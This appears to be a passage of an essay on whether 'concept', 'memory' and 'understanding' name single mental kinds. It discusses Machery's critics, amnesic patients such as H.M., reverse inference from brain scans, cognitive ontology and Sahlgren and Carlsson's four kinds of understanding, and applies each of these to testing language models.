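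The words "in a sense" encourage people to look for two senses, and Machery admits that he has no clear evidence about what people would say if those words were left out. He also doesn't make clear which concept has split. In his summary, he says people have two concepts of *tomato*. But when he defends the argument against the psychologist Frank Keil, he says people can both agree and disagree that tomatoes are vegetables because "vegetable" is ambiguous. If so, people may have one concept of tomatoes and two of vegetables.

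Scarantino thinks Coordination is too strict and suggests that the parts of a concept need only work together in some way, as the parts of an elephant do. For example, people may form a prototype partly by abstracting from exemplars, and their theories may affect which features they include. Machery replies that this would count obviously distinct concepts as one. A zoologist's beliefs about animals in general influence what she learns about a new species, but she still has separate concepts of animals and of that species.

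That reply does not cover another of Scarantino's examples, which comes from Keil's research. Keil described a raccoon that somebody had altered to look exactly like a skunk without changing its insides. People judged that it was still a raccoon, even though it fitted their prototype of a skunk. They let their theory overrule their prototype, as the man did with the grandmother, so they met Machery's own condition of Coordination. Keil did not find the same pattern for artefacts. Perhaps people have one hybrid concept of raccoons but two concepts of some other things, in which case neither Machery nor the hybrid theorists are right in general.

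### Are the processes distinct?

The fourth claim, about distinct processes, is the hardest to establish. James Virtel and Gualtiero Piccinini doubt that it holds for prototypes and exemplars. The most convincing evidence would be a *double dissociation*, with one patient who could classify by prototypes but not by exemplars and another who could do the reverse. Machery discusses only one relevant patient, E.P., who could still sort dot patterns into categories although amnesia prevented him from recognising patterns he had seen. But E.P. may not have been using a stored prototype, since healthy people can do about as well on that test without studying any patterns beforehand, relying only on short-term memory.

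The mathematics also doesn't separate the processes, because psychologists can build both prototype and exemplar models by adding or multiplying. Prototype models usually add up the features that match, while exemplar models usually multiply, as Medin and Schaffer's does.

Machery responded that even if people use prototypes and exemplars in the same process, they use theories in a different one. That would be enough to prevent psychologists from generalising about how people use concepts. Virtel, in *A Response to Machery's Response*, answered that a theory of dogs could simply be a prototype with some causal information added. In the comments below that post, Machery admitted that he had underestimated how hard it is to find evidence about cognitive processes, but he still maintained that similarity matters when people use prototypes and not when they use theories. Piccinini replied that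 this depends on how we measure similarity, since the measure could include causal information. But if the measure may include anything a person knows, no experiment could count against Piccinini's reply.

David Danks tries to unify prototypes, exemplars and theories mathematically. He has proved that all three can be represented as graphical models, which are networks of nodes and links that show how things depend on one another. Machery points out that ecologists, neuroscientists and economists all use differential equations, but nobody concludes from this that predators, nerve impulses and money belong to one kind. Similarly, if one artificial neural network produced all three types of classification, that alone would not show that it used one kind of knowledge for them.

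### Is there work that only "concept" can do?

Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, agrees with Machery that there are several kinds of concept, and lists more of them than Machery does. As a pluralist, he keeps the category "concept" because he thinks concepts form a functional kind, a class whose members play the same role in the mind. Concepts let creatures think about things they are not currently perceiving, bring together information about different subjects, and combine ideas freely. For example, someone with the concepts of a dog and a tax return can imagine a dog filling in a tax return.

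He argues that "prototype" cannot replace "concept" because the visual system may have its own prototypes, which would not combine freely with everything else a person can think about. A psychologist who used only the word "prototype" could not say how conceptual prototypes differ from these perceptual ones.

Machery replies that comparative psychologists would learn more by asking which species have prototypes, or something like causal theories, than by asking which have concepts. He also considers free combination an arbitrary requirement for being a concept. If some of our prototypes worked just like the rest but could combine with only a few others, Weiskopf would have to say that they were not concepts. Machery is right that this would be an odd place to draw a sharp line. Free combination is important, as Weiskopf says, but psychologists could study it under its own name.

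Pino and Aguilera (2017), in *Machery's Alternative to Concepts and the Problem of Content*, argue that no available theory of content, meaning what a mental state is about, explains how Machery's three bodies of knowledge could be distinct and yet all be about the same thing. Machery says that a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory can all be about dogs. But he also says that people use the three in very different ways, so if the content of a mental state depends on how people use it, the three should differ in content. They might instead be different ways of thinking about dogs, as the philosopher Gottlob Frege understood the idea. Pino and Aguilera reply that grasping one of these ways of thinking normally requires having a concept, so this explanation would bring back what Machery wanted to remove.

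Machery suggested borrowing the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that a mental state is about dogs if there is a lawlike connection between dogs and its occurrence. Pino and Aguilera object that a prototype of grandmothers and a theory of grandmothers will respond to different people. The prototype responds to grey-haired women with wrinkles, some of whom have no children, and misses grandmothers who look young. Machery had answered a similar objection in 2010 by distinguishing what a concept refers to from what people classify under it. If someone mistakes a wolf for a dog, their concept of a dog doesn't refer to wolves. Pino and Aguilera reply that Machery still has to explain what makes the classification a mistake. A prototype often lacks the information needed to tell a real diamond from a good fake, and a person's theory of diamonds may also be wrong.

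This gap in Machery's account is a weak reason to keep the word "concept". People with a single concept of dogs would also mistake wolves for dogs, so his opponents have to explain error too.

### Does a language model have concepts?

If Machery is right, this question has at least two meanings. In the philosophers' sense of "concept", the question is whether a model can have thoughts about dogs at all. The answer depends on disputes over how words and mental states come to refer to things, which an inventory of the model's knowledge about dogs would not settle. In the psychologists' sense, the question is what knowledge about dogs the model stores and uses by default. A plain "yes" would be uninformative here, because the model might have a good prototype of dogs but a poor theory of them.

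The harm Machery attributes to the word "concept" is easier to see in AI than in psychology. If he is right, an adult typically has all three kinds of knowledge about familiar categories, so a psychologist who finds one can usually assume the others are there too, but an AI researcher cannot. If she reports that a model "has the concept of a dog" because it can identify typical breeds, her readers may expect it to reason well about what makes something a dog. Machery's three kinds also come from research on people, and a model might have only one of them or others that people lack. If every concept in a model turned out to be a prototype, "concept" could name a natural kind in models even though it does not in humans.

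Researchers would have to adapt Machery's definition before applying it to a model. The closest thing a model has to long-term memory is its weights. The prompt is more like a page of notes, so giving a model three examples of a new category in the prompt tests how it uses exemplars, not whether it stores any. To find out what the model retrieves by default, researchers could repeat Barsalou's experiment, measuring the model's internal features instead of reaction times, and check whether a feature for bad smells becomes active when the model reads about a skunk merely sitting under a willow.

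Typicality judgments alone would be poor evidence that a model has a prototype, because a model with only exemplars would produce them too, and so might one that had seen "bird" near "robin" more often than near "penguin". Researchers could learn more by training a model on Medin and Schaffer's nine figures and checking whether it makes more mistakes with 1010, as prototype theory predicts, or with 1110, as exemplar theory predicts. They could also train the model again without one of the figures. If it stores exemplars, its answers should change most for figures that closely resemble the missing one.

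For theory-like knowledge, AI researchers could adapt Keil's story of the raccoon. They should use invented animals, since the original may well be in the model's training data. The model would first learn what causes the animals' features and then classify an animal whose appearance had changed but whose underlying causes had not. To test for distinct processes, researchers could disable the circuits behind each type of judgment in turn. They can produce a double dissociation deliberately, if one exists, whereas neuropsychologists have to wait for patients with the right injuries.

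Psychologists often study prototypes by asking people to list the properties of a category. *The Grounding Gap* found that models are especially unlike people on this task, so their prototypes may differ from ours, although a model's list could also be a poor guide to what it uses when it classifies things. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models can define a haiku and then fail to write one, which raises the question of Connection. If retrieving the definition did nothing to help a model write haikus, Machery would say that the model had two concepts of a haiku. To show that, researchers would have to compare the haikus it writes with and without the definition in its prompt.

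A talk from January 2026, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, recommends borrowing tests that scientists devised for animals, infants and people with brain injuries. The speaker suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept" that earlier researchers overlooked. The abstract gives no data for this. If it is true, it would be a mistake to test models only for prototypes, exemplars and theories. Psychologists drew up that list to explain how people's behavior varies from task to task, so it could easily leave out an ability that every person has and a model lacks.

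## How neuroscience revises its list of mental capacities

Psychologists inferred prototypes, exemplars and theories mainly from how healthy people classify things. Neuroscientists can also study the brain, and since the 1950s they have used evidence from brain injuries and scans to split some mental capacities, merge others and question whether a few exist. Their most successful revision was to memory.

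### What H.M. lost and kept

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, had epileptic seizures so severe that he could not work. In September 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to reduce the seizures. They became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that he had not learned his new address ten months after his family moved down the street. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was even if he had used it the day before. Half an hour after eating lunch with Brenda Milner, he did not remember having eaten.

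H.M. still had vivid memories of his early life, and he could keep a three-figure number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted him. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, but he scored only 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. Scoville and Milner wrote that he seemed fairly normal to a casual observer because his "understanding and reasoning are undiminished". They had tested his abstract thinking and found no problems. But his good scores show only that whatever those tests measure can work without the missing tissue, not that understanding is a single capacity. A normal memory score before 1953 would not have shown that memory was a single capacity either.

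Milner reported in 1962 that H.M. could learn a new skill. She asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he became faster and made fewer errors, although each day he did not remember having done it before. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that he retained the skill over a year. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) reported in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* that he also learned some very simple mazes, though extremely slowly.

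These results did not immediately persuade researchers to split memory. According to *Learning to remember*, researchers treated learning a movement as a special case, less cognitive than other kinds of memory. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire weakened that view by asking amnesic patients to read aloud groups of three words printed in mirror image. The patients got faster at the same rate as healthy people and still had the skill three months later. Healthy people became especially quick at groups of words that were repeated, but the patients benefited much less from the repetition. So in a single task, the patients learned to read mirrored text at a normal rate but remembered particular words poorly.

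Cohen and Squire distinguished *declarative* memory, which covers facts and events a person can consciously recall, from *procedural* memory, which covers skills. "Procedural" soon proved too narrow. In *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems*, Squire and Zola (1996) list other tasks that people can do without conscious memory, such as learning an artificial grammar and abstracting a prototype. They call the whole group "nondeclarative". That term groups abilities by what they lack, so we shouldn't expect a finding about one to hold for the others.

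Researchers have continued to divide nondeclarative memory. In *priming*, seeing a word affects how someone responds later. For example, a person who has recently read "episode" is more likely to complete "epi-" as "episode" than as "epilepsy". H.M. showed normal priming on this test with words he had known before his operation, but not with words that entered the dictionary after 1965. When he had to read words that flashed up very briefly, having seen a word before helped him as much as it helped healthy people, with both sets of words. The two tests of priming therefore seem to depend on different processes.

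The boundary between declarative and nondeclarative memory is also less clear than textbooks suggest. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he traced the star, and that he used them. He knew those facts while he was tracing, even though he forgot them afterwards, so his case doesn't show that a skill is possible without knowledge of facts. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, Emma Gregory and colleagues studied L.S.J., an amnesic patient who had lost much of her knowledge about famous artworks but kept facts related to her own skills in art, music, flying and driving.

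H.M. could even learn some facts with enough practice. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the house he moved to five years after his operation. He had walked through its rooms thousands of times, and part of the brain tissue people use to learn the layout of places had survived.

Over twelve weeks, researchers repeatedly showed three-word sentences to E.P., the amnesic patient who could sort dot patterns. He gradually got better at supplying the last word, but he gave no sign of knowing that he had learned anything, and he did much worse when a synonym replaced the middle word. He had learned the content of facts but couldn't use it as healthy people do. A language model that completes a sentence correctly might have learned it in a similarly inflexible way, so a test of what the model knows should include rewordings.

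### What a dissociation can show

H.M. is an example of a *single* dissociation, in which a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. The tasks may need different capacities, or they may need the same capacity, with the failed task needing more of it. In 1998 Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed how the second explanation could work. Amnesic patients often classify new patterns nearly as well as healthy people but are much worse at recognising patterns they have seen. Nosofsky and Zaki reproduced this result with a model that used a single store of remembered examples for both tasks. When they reduced the model's ability to tell memories apart, its recognition became much worse but its classification only slightly worse.

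A *double* dissociation is harder to explain away. Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire found one in 1996 by asking people to predict rain or sunshine from a set of cards. Each card predicted the weather only some of the time, so remembering individual trials helped little. Amnesic patients at first improved at a normal rate but remembered little about the session. People with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but did not learn to predict the weather.

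Suppose that both abilities depend on the amount *r* of a single resource, and that having more of it never makes anyone worse at either. If an amnesic patient remembers less than a Parkinson's patient, then

$$r_{\text{amnesic}} < r_{\text{Parkinson's}}$$

But if the Parkinson's patient is worse at predicting the weather, then

$$r_{\text{Parkinson's}} < r_{\text{amnesic}}$$

These can't both be true, so a single resource can't explain the results. The same reasoning counted against ranking Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a single scale of ability, because each beat the other on some types of impossible request.

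Ruling out a single resource doesn't show that there are two separate mechanisms. In 1995 David Plaut simulated brain damage in an artificial neural network that produced the meanings of written words. Damage to one set of connections mainly impaired abstract words, while severe damage to another mainly impaired concrete ones. But the network used both sets for both kinds of word, so neither set was a mechanism for just one kind. Similarly, even a clean double dissociation in a language model wouldn't show what the disabled parts normally do. Researchers would also have to trace how the model uses them.

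Neuroscientists accept the division of memory because several lines of evidence support it. Damage to different parts of the brain impairs different abilities, and the abilities also differ in how quickly people acquire them and whether people are aware of having acquired them. Splitting "understanding" with the same confidence would require comparable evidence.

### Why the word "memory" survived

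Neuroscientists who study declarative memory and those who study skills both still say they study memory. The general word does little harm because they usually specify which type they mean and nobody expects a single theory to cover every type. Machery objected to "concept" mainly because psychologists were still looking for a single theory of all concepts.

The word "memory" is also useful when researchers don't yet know which type of memory they have found. *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (Francken, Slors and Craver, 2022) quotes a definition of memory as, roughly, an internal change, produced by experience, that alters how a system will respond to particular stimuli. This definition is broad enough for David Glanzman's laboratory to ask whether an injection of RNA can transfer a memory from one sea slug to another. It also covers every trained language model,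 since training changes the model's weights and therefore its responses, so saying that a model has memory in this sense tells us almost nothing about it.

Neuroscientists have also merged some mental categories. In 2007 Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five patients with damage to the hippocampus to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach in a tropical bay. Four of them gave fragmentary descriptions with little detail. Brain scans from around the same time showed that remembering one's past and imagining one's future activate many of the same regions. Some researchers concluded that people remember events by using a more general capacity to construct scenes.

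The evidence is mixed, because Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that other patients with hippocampal damage could imagine the future normally. If the merger is correct, remembering your last birthday party may have more in common with imagining your next one than with remembering that Paris is the capital of France. Neuroscientists would then have split memory and grouped one of the parts with imagining the future, which nobody had called memory.

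### Inferring a mental process from a scan

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows which brain regions are active by tracking changes in blood oxygen. Researchers can't use it to revise the list quickly by counting regions and giving each one a capacity because, as Cathy Price and Karl Friston explained in 2005, regions and capacities don't match one to one. Naming pictures, reading braille and deciding whether two words rhyme all activate some of the same regions. People can also activate different regions while doing what seems to be the same thing. Francken and colleagues give an example from memory research, where recalling a list of words and recalling a childhood experience activate partly different regions.

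Price and Friston suggested describing each brain region's function in a way that fits everything the region does. For an area on the underside of the brain that others had associated with reading words, they proposed "sensorimotor integration". With this description, researchers don't have to call the same area a reading centre, a picture-naming centre and a braille centre. But a description broad enough to cover all those tasks may also fit many other regions, so it might not show what is special about this one.

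Researchers often argue from activity in a region to the mental process behind it. For instance, they might see activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that matters for speech, and conclude that the person was using language. This is a *reverse inference*, and Russell Poldrack showed in 2006 how to measure its strength with Bayes' rule. If *L* means that a task involves language and *A* means that Broca's area is active, then

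$$P(L \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(A \mid L)\,P(L) + P(A \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L)}$$

Poldrack took his figures from a database of published imaging experiments:

| Type of comparison | Broca's area active | Broca's area not active |
|---|---|---|
| Involves language | 166 | 703 |
| Does not involve language | 199 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of the 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Suppose that before seeing the scan we thought there was a 50% chance that the task involved language. Then

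$$P(L \mid A) = \frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

The scan raises the probability that the task involved language from 50% to 69%, which is useful but far from conclusive. The result also depends on the starting probability. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language. If we start from that figure, the scan raises the probability to just 45%, so the task is still more likely not to have involved language.

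Bayes' rule corrects overconfidence about which process a person is using, but we can't use it to check whether we have the right list of processes. We could let *L* mean "the task uses blue pictures" and still calculate a probability for *L*. Looking at blue pictures would not be a basic mental capacity, even if a brain region were active more often for blue pictures than for others.

### Letting the data suggest the categories

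Poldrack and others have therefore tried to use large collections of results to test the categories themselves. In 2010 Agatha Lenartowicz, Poldrack and colleagues studied "cognitive control", the abilities people use to keep their thoughts and actions in line with their goals. Researchers had divided it into components such as working memory, choosing a response, inhibiting a response and switching between tasks. Lenartowicz and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to identify from the brain activity in an experiment which component the experimenters had meant to study. If two components use different brain systems, the classifier should tell them apart.

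The classifier could distinguish some of the components, but it did poorly with task switching. Task switching may not be a separate capacity, in which case the list should be shorter. But the classifier could also have failed because there were too few experiments or because fMRI is too coarse to show the difference. Success is ambiguous too, because if experimenters usually study working memory with letters and response inhibition with faces, a classifier could separate the two by detecting letters and faces.

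In 2019, Ian Eisenberg and colleagues revised the category "self-regulation" without brain scans, by testing whether it names one capacity. Psychologists measure self-regulation with tasks, such as stopping a movement at short notice, and with questionnaires that ask, for example, how well someone resists temptation. The team gave 522 people many of both and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures on which the same people tend to score high or low. The tasks formed five groups and the questionnaires twelve, and people's task results were only weakly related to how they described their own self-control.

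The questionnaires modestly predicted some outcomes in people's lives, such as problems with alcohol, while the tasks mostly did not. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent psychological construct. This looks like good evidence against treating a task and a questionnaire as two measures of one thing, as many psychologists had done. But factor analysis detects only what varies between people, so it would miss a capacity that everybody had to the same degree, even if every task required it. Many laboratory tasks were also designed to produce similar results in everyone, which makes them poor at ranking people.

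The most ambitious such project, by Elizabeth Beam and colleagues in 2021, drew on nearly 20,000 brain-imaging articles. The team recorded which words for mental functions appeared with activity in which brain structures. An algorithm grouped the structures by their associated words, and each group became a proposed domain of mental function. When the team tested these domains on articles they had set aside, the links between words and brain structures held up better than those in two frameworks written by experts, one of which was the standard American manual of psychiatric disorders.

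That test is better than asking whether the new categories sound sensible, because it measures whether findings about some members of a category hold for the rest, which is step 1 of the argument for splitting. But the manual was a weak comparison, since psychiatrists did not write it to classify brain activity. The new domains also used the vocabulary of the articles, whose authors already believed in memory, emotion and attention.

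Databases such as Neurosynth store activation results under the capacity that each experiment is supposed to measure. In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Burnston argues that because these databases start from the existing list of capacities, they give researchers no particular way of improving it. This is slightly too strong. If a classifier using such data can't distinguish task switching from similar capacities, that gives us some reason to remove task switching from the list. However, such databases can't easily reveal a capacity that nobody has thought to look for.

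Burnston would change the aim of the research, because he thinks capacities like memory and attention don't explain behaviour at all. He treats them as rules of thumb that help scientists notice differences between tasks, and he explains behaviour by how the brain processes information in each task. On this view, a researcher could fully explain how someone sorts a pack of cards without deciding whether the person used working memory.

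### One region, many uses

In 2010 Michael Anderson proposed an explanation for the pattern that troubled Price and Friston. He argued that evolution and learning constantly put old brain circuits to new uses, which he calls *neural reuse*. For example, Broca's area helps people prepare movements and recognise actions as well as speak. Anderson reviewed 1,469 imaging experiments from eleven task domains, such as vision, language and reasoning. When he divided the cortex into 66 large regions, a typical region was active in about nine of the eleven domains. Some of that overlap came from the regions' size, but much of it remained when he used nearly a thousand smaller ones.

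He also predicted that recently evolved capacities would use more widely scattered regions than older ones, because more existing circuits would have been available to reuse when they evolved. Language did turn out to use more scattered regions than vision or attention.

If Anderson is right, two capacities can differ even though they use the same regions, because the regions may work together differently, just as "stop" and "pots" use the same letters in a different order. So overlap on a brain scan is weak evidence for merging two capacities. Merging them because one injury impairs both is also risky, since the injured region may have been doing a separate job for each. Anderson proposes instead to describe each region by its pattern of activity across many tasks and to look for a smaller set of factors that would explain those patterns. These factors might not match any word that psychologists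 now use.

Researchers have found the same difficulty in language models, where single units often respond to several unrelated things. This is one reason they look for features instead of trying to assign a meaning to each unit.

### The cycle of kinds

All these methods depend on the tasks that researchers give people. In a *stop-signal task*, a person presses a key whenever a face appears, unless they get a signal to stop. Experimenters vary the timing of the signal and estimate how long the person takes to cancel the movement. In a *Simon task*, a person may have to press a left-hand button in response to something on the right, which usually slows them down because they have started to respond on the right. Psychologists use both tasks to measure "response inhibition". Francken and colleagues ask how anybody knows that the two tasks measure the same capacity, since the Simon task could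 equally test how people choose between responses. They call this the *operationalization problem*.

One could check whether both tasks use the same mechanism in the brain, but someone would have to decide which differences between mechanisms to ignore. Craver raised this difficulty using the example of kidneys and dialysis machines, and Francken and colleagues call it the *abstraction problem*. For example, the brain uses predictions to pick out a picture from visual noise. It might do so by suppressing what it expects, so that only surprises remain, or by strengthening the signals that match its expectations. These count as one mechanism if described loosely as using predictions to see better, but as two if described in more detail.

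We also have to decide where a mechanism ends, which is the *boundary problem*. An electromagnet stops attracting iron when someone switches off the power, but we could count the power supply as part of the magnet or as something the magnet needs. Similarly, when someone looks at a noisy picture, different interpretations compete in the brain until one wins. We could count the losing interpretations as part of the mechanism or as background.

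Francken and colleagues argue that we can solve the abstraction and boundary problems only by asking which parts and differences matter for the capacity we want to explain. But we went to the brain to find out what that capacity was. They call this circle the *cycle of kinds*:

1. To decide whether two tasks measure one capacity, researchers compare the mechanisms behind them.
2. To compare the mechanisms, they choose a level of detail and a boundary for each.
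3. To make those choices, they rely on an idea of the capacity.
4. To say what that capacity does, they rely on tasks that they think require it.

They do not think the circle is vicious, because researchers can return to the beginning with better tasks and a better idea of the capacity. Hasok Chang describes how scientists did this with temperature, each round improving on the last even though they had no certain starting point. They started with the feeling of heat, built instruments that roughly agreed with it, and eventually trusted the instruments enough to correct the feeling.

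The comparison is encouraging but may be too flattering. Thermometers made of different materials came to agree closely, and physicists found a theory that explained why, but neither has happened with the tasks and questionnaires for self-regulation. Francken and colleagues admit that scientists could settle on a scheme in which tasks, capacities and mechanisms fit one another even though a very different scheme would have worked better.

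Their argument rules out choosing the categories from brain evidence alone. For example, Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic but got the right answers by watching for small, unconscious movements in the person asking the questions. Investigators discovered this by changing the conditions of the test, without looking inside the horse's brain.

*How to build a cognitive ontology*, a more recent proposal, accepts the argument and starts from tasks instead of the brain. To revise "working memory", for example, researchers would collect the tasks used to study it, such as repeating a list of digits and repeating the list backwards. They would group the tasks in several ways, such as by the brain activity they produce, their history in the literature and expert opinion. Then they would weight these groupings according to what they wanted the categories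 for, combine them and name the results. In an invented example, working memory divides into keeping information in mind and manipulating it.

This procedure requires researchers to state their purposes, and it lets a clinic that predicts dementia use different categories from a laboratory that studies healthy brains. But no one has yet used it to produce a revised category from real data, and the method for choosing the weights is still to be worked out. Researchers who already wanted to divide working memory in two could probably find weights that would do it. To guard against this, they would need to fix the weights in advance and check whether the new groups predicted something they had not used to form those groups.

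The cycle of kinds also affects research on AI. Scientists have made a version of the stop-signal task for sheep, and Francken and colleagues ask whether sheep and humans control their actions in the same way when they do it. We can also ask whether GPT-5 and humans reach their answers in the same way when they read the stories about Mary and the mouldy Pringles. People probably work out what Mary knows when they say that she will pay for the chips. But that is an assumption about how people do the task, and a model could reach the same answer in a different way.

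The boundary problem may be worse for AI than for brains. Many AI agents write notes to a file and read them later, and engineers call the file the agent's memory. If H.M. had kept a diary, most neurologists would have said that he had found a way to manage without declarative memory, not that it had returned. Whether an agent's file is part of its memory or a substitute for memory depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, and examining the model's weights won't settle that.

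### Classifying capacities by descent

Griffiths appealed to homology, or shared descent, to explain why findings about fear in rats carry over to people. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, propose homology as a general way to decide which capacities are the same across species. They rely on a recent account by James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Günter Wagner, in which two traits are homologous if the same *character identity mechanism* produces them during development. Such a mechanism has a recognisable structure, the trait can't develop without it, and evolution has conserved it across species.

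Krickel and Goddu extend this from body parts to mental capacities. The relevant mechanisms are those through which an animal acquires a capacity, so they can include learning and the environment as well as the brain. Krickel and Goddu compare human grammar with birdsong. Children need to hear people speaking, and young songbirds need to hear adults singing. Both produce a rough early form, such as babbling, before they talk or sing properly. Some neurons that birds need for learning songs also resemble cells in the mammalian cortex. Krickel and Goddu don't claim that these similarities make grammar and birdsong the same capacity. To show that, researchers would have to identify everything necessary for developing each one and find the same conserved mechanism at work in both.

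This proposal helps researchers avoid merging two capacities just because they look alike, or splitting one capacity in two because one species is better at it. It doesn't fully escape the cycle of kinds, though, because researchers still have to decide how much detail to include when asking whether a child and a young bird have the same developmental mechanism.

By a strict standard of homology, no capacity of a language model is the same as a human one, because models and humans have no common ancestor. If homology were our only test, we would conclude that AI shares no mental capacities with people before anyone had examined an AI system, which seems a good reason to use other tests too.

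We could drop the requirement that evolution has conserved the mechanism, and define a shared capacity only as one that a model acquires as a child does. For language, current models still don't seem to qualify. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by early adolescence and uses language with other people from the start, while a large model first learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. A future system that learned from a child's experience might be a better candidate. But the looser definition loses much of what made homology useful, because common descent gives us some reason to expect similarities that nobody has checked yet, and similar learning may not.

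Language models do inherit things from one another. A company may adapt copies of one large model to make two products. Both start with the same weights, so a circuit that researchers find in one has a good chance of being in the other, unless further training has changed it. This is similar enough to common descent to support the same sort of inference. Two models that different companies trained from scratch are less closely related in this sense, even if they have similar designs and learned from much of the same text.

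Models also get their vocabulary, many of their facts and probably some of their patterns of argument from people, who wrote most of the text that models learn from. But the text doesn't transmit the mechanisms people used to produce it. Similarly, a parrot learns "hello" from its owner but makes the sound with a syrinx, an organ deep in its chest, rather than a larynx.

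## What "understanding" may divide into

Neuroscientists split memory into different kinds because the amnesic patient H.M. could learn to trace a star in a mirror but couldn't remember having done it. People who have tried to split understanding have mostly started from how we use the word or from what AI researchers measure, and it is often unclear what kind of thing they are listing.

Malaria and typhoid both cause fever, but they are different diseases and need different drugs. Doctors could also disagree about what a fever is. Somebody with heatstroke has one if a fever is any high body temperature, but not if the body must have raised its own target temperature. Fevers also range from mild to high. So a list of "types of fever" might contain kinds of illness, rival theories of what a fever is, or degrees of temperature. Only a list of kinds gives us a reason to split the category.

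### Understanding a fire, a subject and a sentence

Philosophers who study knowledge usually distinguish understanding *why* something happened, understanding a *subject matter* such as chemistry, and understanding *language*. Duncan Pritchard imagines a child whose parent tells him that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The child has no idea how wiring could start a fire. He understands the sentence, and arguably he knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand why it did.

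Understanding why and understanding a subject are less clearly different kinds of understanding. Someone who understands chemistry understands why iron rusts, why salt dissolves and thousands of other things, as well as how these explanations fit together. Kareem Khalifa argues that understanding a subject amounts to understanding explanations like these. If he is right, the chemist has a great deal of the same kind of understanding that the child lacks. Jonathan Kvanvig's account is broader because it includes grasping logical and conceptual connections that don't explain why anything happened.

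Philosophers also have several theories of what understanding is. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) go through some of them in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, where they argue that we should re-engineer the concept for AI. They imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. According to causal theories such as James Woodward's, she should ask whether the model's answers track what would happen if someone intervened on the disease. On Alison Hills's theory, understanding is a set of abilities, so the doctor should ask whether the model can also handle new cases. Others think understanding means grasping how things are connected, so she should check that the diagnosis fits the model's other answers about complications and treatment. Still others think it means unifying many facts, so she should ask whether the model has found a rule behind the cases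 it learned from.

Philosophers usually present these as rival theories of one thing. A good doctor would pass all four tests, so it is hard to tell from her case which theory is right. But rival theories can turn out to describe different kinds, as Machery says happened with prototypes, exemplars and theories. Showing this for understanding would require evidence that some systems consistently pass one of the doctor's tests and fail another, and that successes on each test have a common source specific to that test.

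### Four ways to understand "door"

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) wrote *The Singleton Fallacy* in reply to critics who thought that models trained only on text could never understand it. Two of them, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, had defined understanding as pairing an expression with its correct meaning. Sahlgren and Carlsson object that this treats understanding as a single thing. They define the singleton fallacy as assuming that a term refers to one uniform phenomenon when it covers many, connected only by what Ludwig Wittgenstein called family resemblances. Members of a family may resemble each other in their noses, eyes or walk without all sharing any one feature.

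Their simplest example is the word "door", which a person can understand in at least four ways:

- *Structural*: she can use "door" correctly in sentences and swap it for similar words.
- *Referential*: she can picture a door or point to one.
- *Social*: when somebody carrying a heavy box looks at her and calls out "door!", she realises that they want it opened.
- *Performative*: she can open the door, or at least try to.

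Someone who points at the door and replies "yes, it is" has understood the word but not the request. Someone who offers to carry the box has misread the request but still helped.

Sahlgren and Carlsson thought that the text-only models of 2021 had only structural understanding, but they saw no theoretical reason to deny that this was real understanding. They were willing to say that a model that could also match words to pictures would have visual understanding as well. Many current models accept images and some can operate a computer, so "purely structural" no longer describes them well.

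They also argue that a single definition gives absurd results. Suppose understanding language means recognising what a speaker intends. A simple scripted chatbot for booking restaurant tables can sort a customer's replies into a few intentions, so it would understand language more fully than a model with near-human scores in reading comprehension. They conclude that no single scale of understanding can rank the two.

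This is a good reply to Bender and Koller's definition, but it doesn't establish four kinds. The four responses to "door" could be four signs of one thing, just as wet pavement, noise on the roof and drops on an outstretched hand are all signs of rain. It can also be reasonable to assume that a word covers one phenomenon. Chemists were right to look for something shared by burning and rusting, which look less alike than any two of these responses.

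Performative understanding has the weakest claim to be a separate kind. Sahlgren and Carlsson also discuss the instruction to do a backflip and land in a split, which most of us understand but could not carry out. They count a failed attempt as understanding, but a paralysed gymnast, who can't move to attempt it, probably understands the instruction better than we do. Social understanding is a better candidate, because a person could know what "door" means and still regularly miss what other people want when they say it. To treat it as a kind, though, we would need to know what produces the successes and failures, which Sahlgren and Carlsson don't try to find out.

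### A menu of theories

In a more recent framework, Chen, Grimm and colleagues ask people to specify what they mean before they argue. *Machine understanding* (2026) treats every claim about understanding as having the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target. S could be language models in general, one trained model, a model with access to the internet, or a model and its user working together. T could be English grammar, the meanings of words or a particular person. Speakers must then say whether an agent's file of notes belongs to the system, although this doesn't solve the boundary problem.

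The speaker must also say what understanding is. It may be something inside the system, such as a representation of how the parts of the target depend on one another (a *model-based* account), or it may be what the system can do (an *ability-based* account). Researchers who look for features and circuits often assume something like the model-based account, while those who design benchmarks tend to assume the ability-based one.

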